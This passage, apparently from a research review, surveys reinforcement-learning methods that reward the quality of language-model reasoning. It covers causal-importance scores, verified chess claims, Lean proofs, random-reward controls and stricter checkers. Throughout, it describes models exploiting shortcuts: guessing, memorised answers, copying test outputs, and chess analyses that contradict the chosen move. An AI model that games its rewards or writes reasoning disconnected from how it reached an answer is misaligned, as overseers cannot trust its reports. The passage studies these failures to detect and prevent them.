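$$o \times w, \qquad w = \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(e_r \mid x, y, e_q)}{\pi_\theta(e_r \mid e_q)}\right].$$

This is a quality-scaled reward with $w$ as the score. The equivalence is approximate because language models follow Bayes' rule only approximately when the order of a text changes. The logarithm of $w$ correlated above 0.8 with evidence gain, the measure of usefulness that Mei and colleagues had found to track quality ratings.

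They added the examples to the GRPO variant DAPO and tested the trained models without examples. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.9% to 56.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.3% to 67.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each training step took less than 5% longer. The gains were largest on the hardest third of the problems, where accuracy rose from 23.1% to 26.0% for the smaller model and from 39.2% to 43.2% for the larger one.

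Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose, from 28.4% to 34.2% for the smaller model and from 45.9% to 49.8% for the larger. DeepSeek had released both starting models before that contest took place, so recalled answers are unlikely to explain the gains. This is stronger evidence than an improvement on older problems, but the models could still have reached right answers by guessing, relying on unproved patterns or making errors that cancelled out.

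DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the solutions higher quality ratings as training went on. The worked examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so the trained model may have learned to imitate a stronger model's style, or the examples may have helped it solve more problems during training. A control using worked examples with right answers but poor reasoning would test whether the quality of their reasoning matters.

### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

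A more direct approach is to reward the model for using its reasoning. Yu and colleagues added one of their two measures to the outcome reward in each run:

$$R = o + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R = o + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}.$$

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning, and causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on it. To save computation, the trainer calculated CIR by cutting each solution at ten points instead of at every token. Weights of 1 worked best, raising the rewarded measure while keeping accuracy close to that of outcome-only training.

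A model could easily raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tested a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question. Scores still improved. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other as well. A rise in the unrewarded measure is better evidence than a rise in the rewarded one, because training had not targeted it.

Causal importance can be higher for a guess than for a derivation. Suppose a model writes irrelevant text, states a guess near the end and then repeats it as the answer. The probability of that answer might stay at 5% for nine of the ten cuts and then jump to 95%. In a steady derivation, it might climb evenly from 5% to 95%. The late guess would score about 2.5 times as high, because early cuts change its answer more. A high score therefore shows that the answer depends on the written text, but that text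 may contain a guess instead of a derivation.

The added reward did not improve accuracy, and it did not reliably improve performance on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers. It did make solutions easier to follow and the answers more dependent on them. These results do not establish whether those solutions would carry over to altered problems.

### Claims that a program can check

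Checking claims with a program removes much of the doubt about the judge. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* trained models to imitate 10,000 structured chess analyses and then trained them with GRPO. One version was rewarded only for its chosen move, and the other was also rewarded for verified claims in its analysis. The table shows how often each model found the best move, the average error in its claimed chances of winning, and how often it chose the move its analysis rated highest.

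| Model and training | Best move | Error in winning chances | Move matches analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96% |
| With move reward | 53.4% | 45 points | 72% |
| With move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 22 points | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 35 points | 98% |
| With move reward | 54.1% | 73 points | 31% |
| With move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 29 points | 99% |

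Training that rewarded only the move greatly improved play but made the written analysis much worse. The Llama model's average error in estimating winning chances reached 73 percentage points. Always claiming a 50% chance would have been more accurate, because that estimate can never be off by more than 50 points. Rewarding the claims in the analysis repaired it without making the moves less accurate.

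A less encouraging interpretation is that the Llama model learned to write an analysis that supports the move it would have chosen anyway. When trained on moves alone, it contradicted its own analysis in 69% of positions and still found the best move more than half the time, so its play can't have depended much on the analysis. Correcting the analysis then hardly changed its accuracy. Researchers could test this interpretation by swapping the claimed winning chances of two candidate moves and seeing whether the model changes its choice.

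The measures in the table are also part of the training reward, so improvement on them is unsurprising. In a separate comparison of trained models matched for accuracy, three language models acted as judges, scoring from 1 to 5. For overall quality, Qwen scored 3.42 with claim rewards and 2.58 without them, and Llama scored 3.27 with them and 2.27 without. The models without claim rewards had also skipped the imitation stage. The gap was among the largest for clarity and among the smallest for relevance to the engine's best moves, so some of the advantage probably came from the tidy format.

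The pattern was similar for grade-school mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Adding claim rewards raised the share of correct arithmetic statements from 66% to 91%, and the share of final answers that matched the preceding reasoning from 62% to 89%. Accuracy stayed at 76%. Claim rewards make explanations more reliable, but these experiments give little sign that the rewards change how the model finds its answers.

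Chen and colleagues used Lean to check the proofs in their logic puzzles. Once a program had translated the puzzles into Lean, Qwen3-8B answered 90.00% correctly without further training. GRPO with a reward for the answer and its format raised this to 92.70%. Adding separate rewards for the three cases in the model's argument, based partly on whether Lean accepted its proofs, raised it to 93.67%. That last gain is about 16 more correct answers on 1,700 test questions, which could be due to chance.

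The complete system reached 96.53%, but it also used Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs during the test, so its reported lead over other methods reflects both better training and extra help at test time. Accuracy fell sharply when the team applied the case rewards to the wrong parts of each response, dropping to 72.75% when they swapped the rewards for "true" and "false". This confirms that the rewards affect the model, but the main results measure how many answers were right, not how many of those rested on invalid proofs.

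### Gains that appear under random rewards

The same study gives reason to be cautious about small gains in accuracy. When Chen and colleagues replaced the reward with random numbers, accuracy still rose from 90.00% to 91.94%, a gain of 1.94 points compared with 2.70 for GRPO.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had found a much larger effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the correct reward with several poor ones. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%.

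| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 29.1 points |
| 1 for matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| 1 at random, half the time | 21.4 points |
| 1 for putting an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are good, so they must have strengthened something the model already did. One candidate is writing solutions as code without running it. The untrained model did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training on any of the poor rewards, the model wrote code in about 90% of its answers.

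The abstract of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 10% can rise only to 12% before clipping stops the increase. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising, though it does limit how far the token can fall. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and behaviour that was already common becomes more common.

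Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Model-Task Alignment Drives Distinct RL Outcomes* (2025) attributes the difference between models to how good each already is at the task. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH-500 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 32.5% to 26.8%. Both models improved on one set of artificial puzzles that they could often solve. Correct rewards did better than random ones in nearly every test.

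Most studies of quality scores compare them with outcome-only training on the same model, so both versions should get this boost, and it can't explain a large difference between them. But the two training methods may strengthen existing habits to different degrees, which could explain a gain of one or two points on a Qwen model. Random scores are a useful control, and when Tan and colleagues tested them, the whole gain disappeared.

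Memorised benchmarks make small gains even harder to interpret. *Model-Task Alignment Drives Distinct RL Outcomes* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, given the first 80% of each AMC 2023 problem, reproduced the rest exactly in 49% of cases, compared with 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of PROF's lead over GRPO on a related Qwen model came from AMC 2023. Because a recalled answer counts as correct, higher accuracy on such a benchmark can't show that a model relies less on recall. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a much clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were new to all the models they tested.

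Another limitation is scale, since all six studies in the first table trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on mathematics. A larger model can solve more problems soundly, which leaves more good solutions for a quality score to reinforce. But it may also be better at writing a convincing argument for an answer it found some other way.

### Making the shortcut fail the check

A trainer can also leave the reasoning unscored and make the right answer harder to reach by a shortcut. The simplest way is to replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. If a model reasons its way to the right answer on only 10% of its attempts and guesses at random on the rest, guesses account for 69% of its right answers when there are four options, but only about 4% when the answer can be any whole number from −100 to 100.

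Requiring open answers does not prevent a model from being rewarded for a memorised result or a rule that happens to suit the question. Catching these requires a check that rejects answers tied to one instance. The clearest example is the set of train puzzles used by Helff and colleagues. Their stricter checker renamed the trains, so a list of names failed and a general rule still passed. The model trained with that checker scored almost the same on both checkers, whereas the model trained with the weak one developed a large gap between the two scores. Unlike the studies of quality scores, this experiment measured reliance on a shortcut directly, but it covered one artificial task, with one run for each checker.

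The same idea could work for mathematics if the trainer has several versions of a problem with different numbers. Suppose a careful derivation succeeds 60% of the time on every version, while a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time on the original and 20% on the altered ones.

| Reward | Careful derivation | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Original and one altered version, both right | 0.36 | 0.18 |
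| Average over the original and three altered versions | 0.60 | 0.375 |

Both of the last two rewards favour the derivation without needing a quality score. Requiring both answers to be right makes rewards rarer, which is a serious drawback on hard problems. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts would get both right only 1% of the time. Averaging avoids this drawback and amounts to adding the altered versions to the training set.

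In programming, extra tests serve the same purpose as altered problems. Hiding them prevents the model from copying the expected outputs, but the models that Zhong and colleagues tested then solved fewer of the original tasks, so some legitimate solutions had depended on seeing the tests. More tests don't guarantee a general solution, since a program can still fail on an input that no test includes.

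Stricter checks suit problems that a program can vary and solve again. This is easy for a word problem about eggs but difficult for an olympiad problem, because a small change can make the question trivial or impossible. Stricter checks also accept any method that keeps working, even if the model can't justify it. That may be enough for a trainer who only needs right answers on new problems. If people must be able to check the argument, the trainer still needs a quality score or a proof checker, and can apply it to answers that have passed the stricter check.
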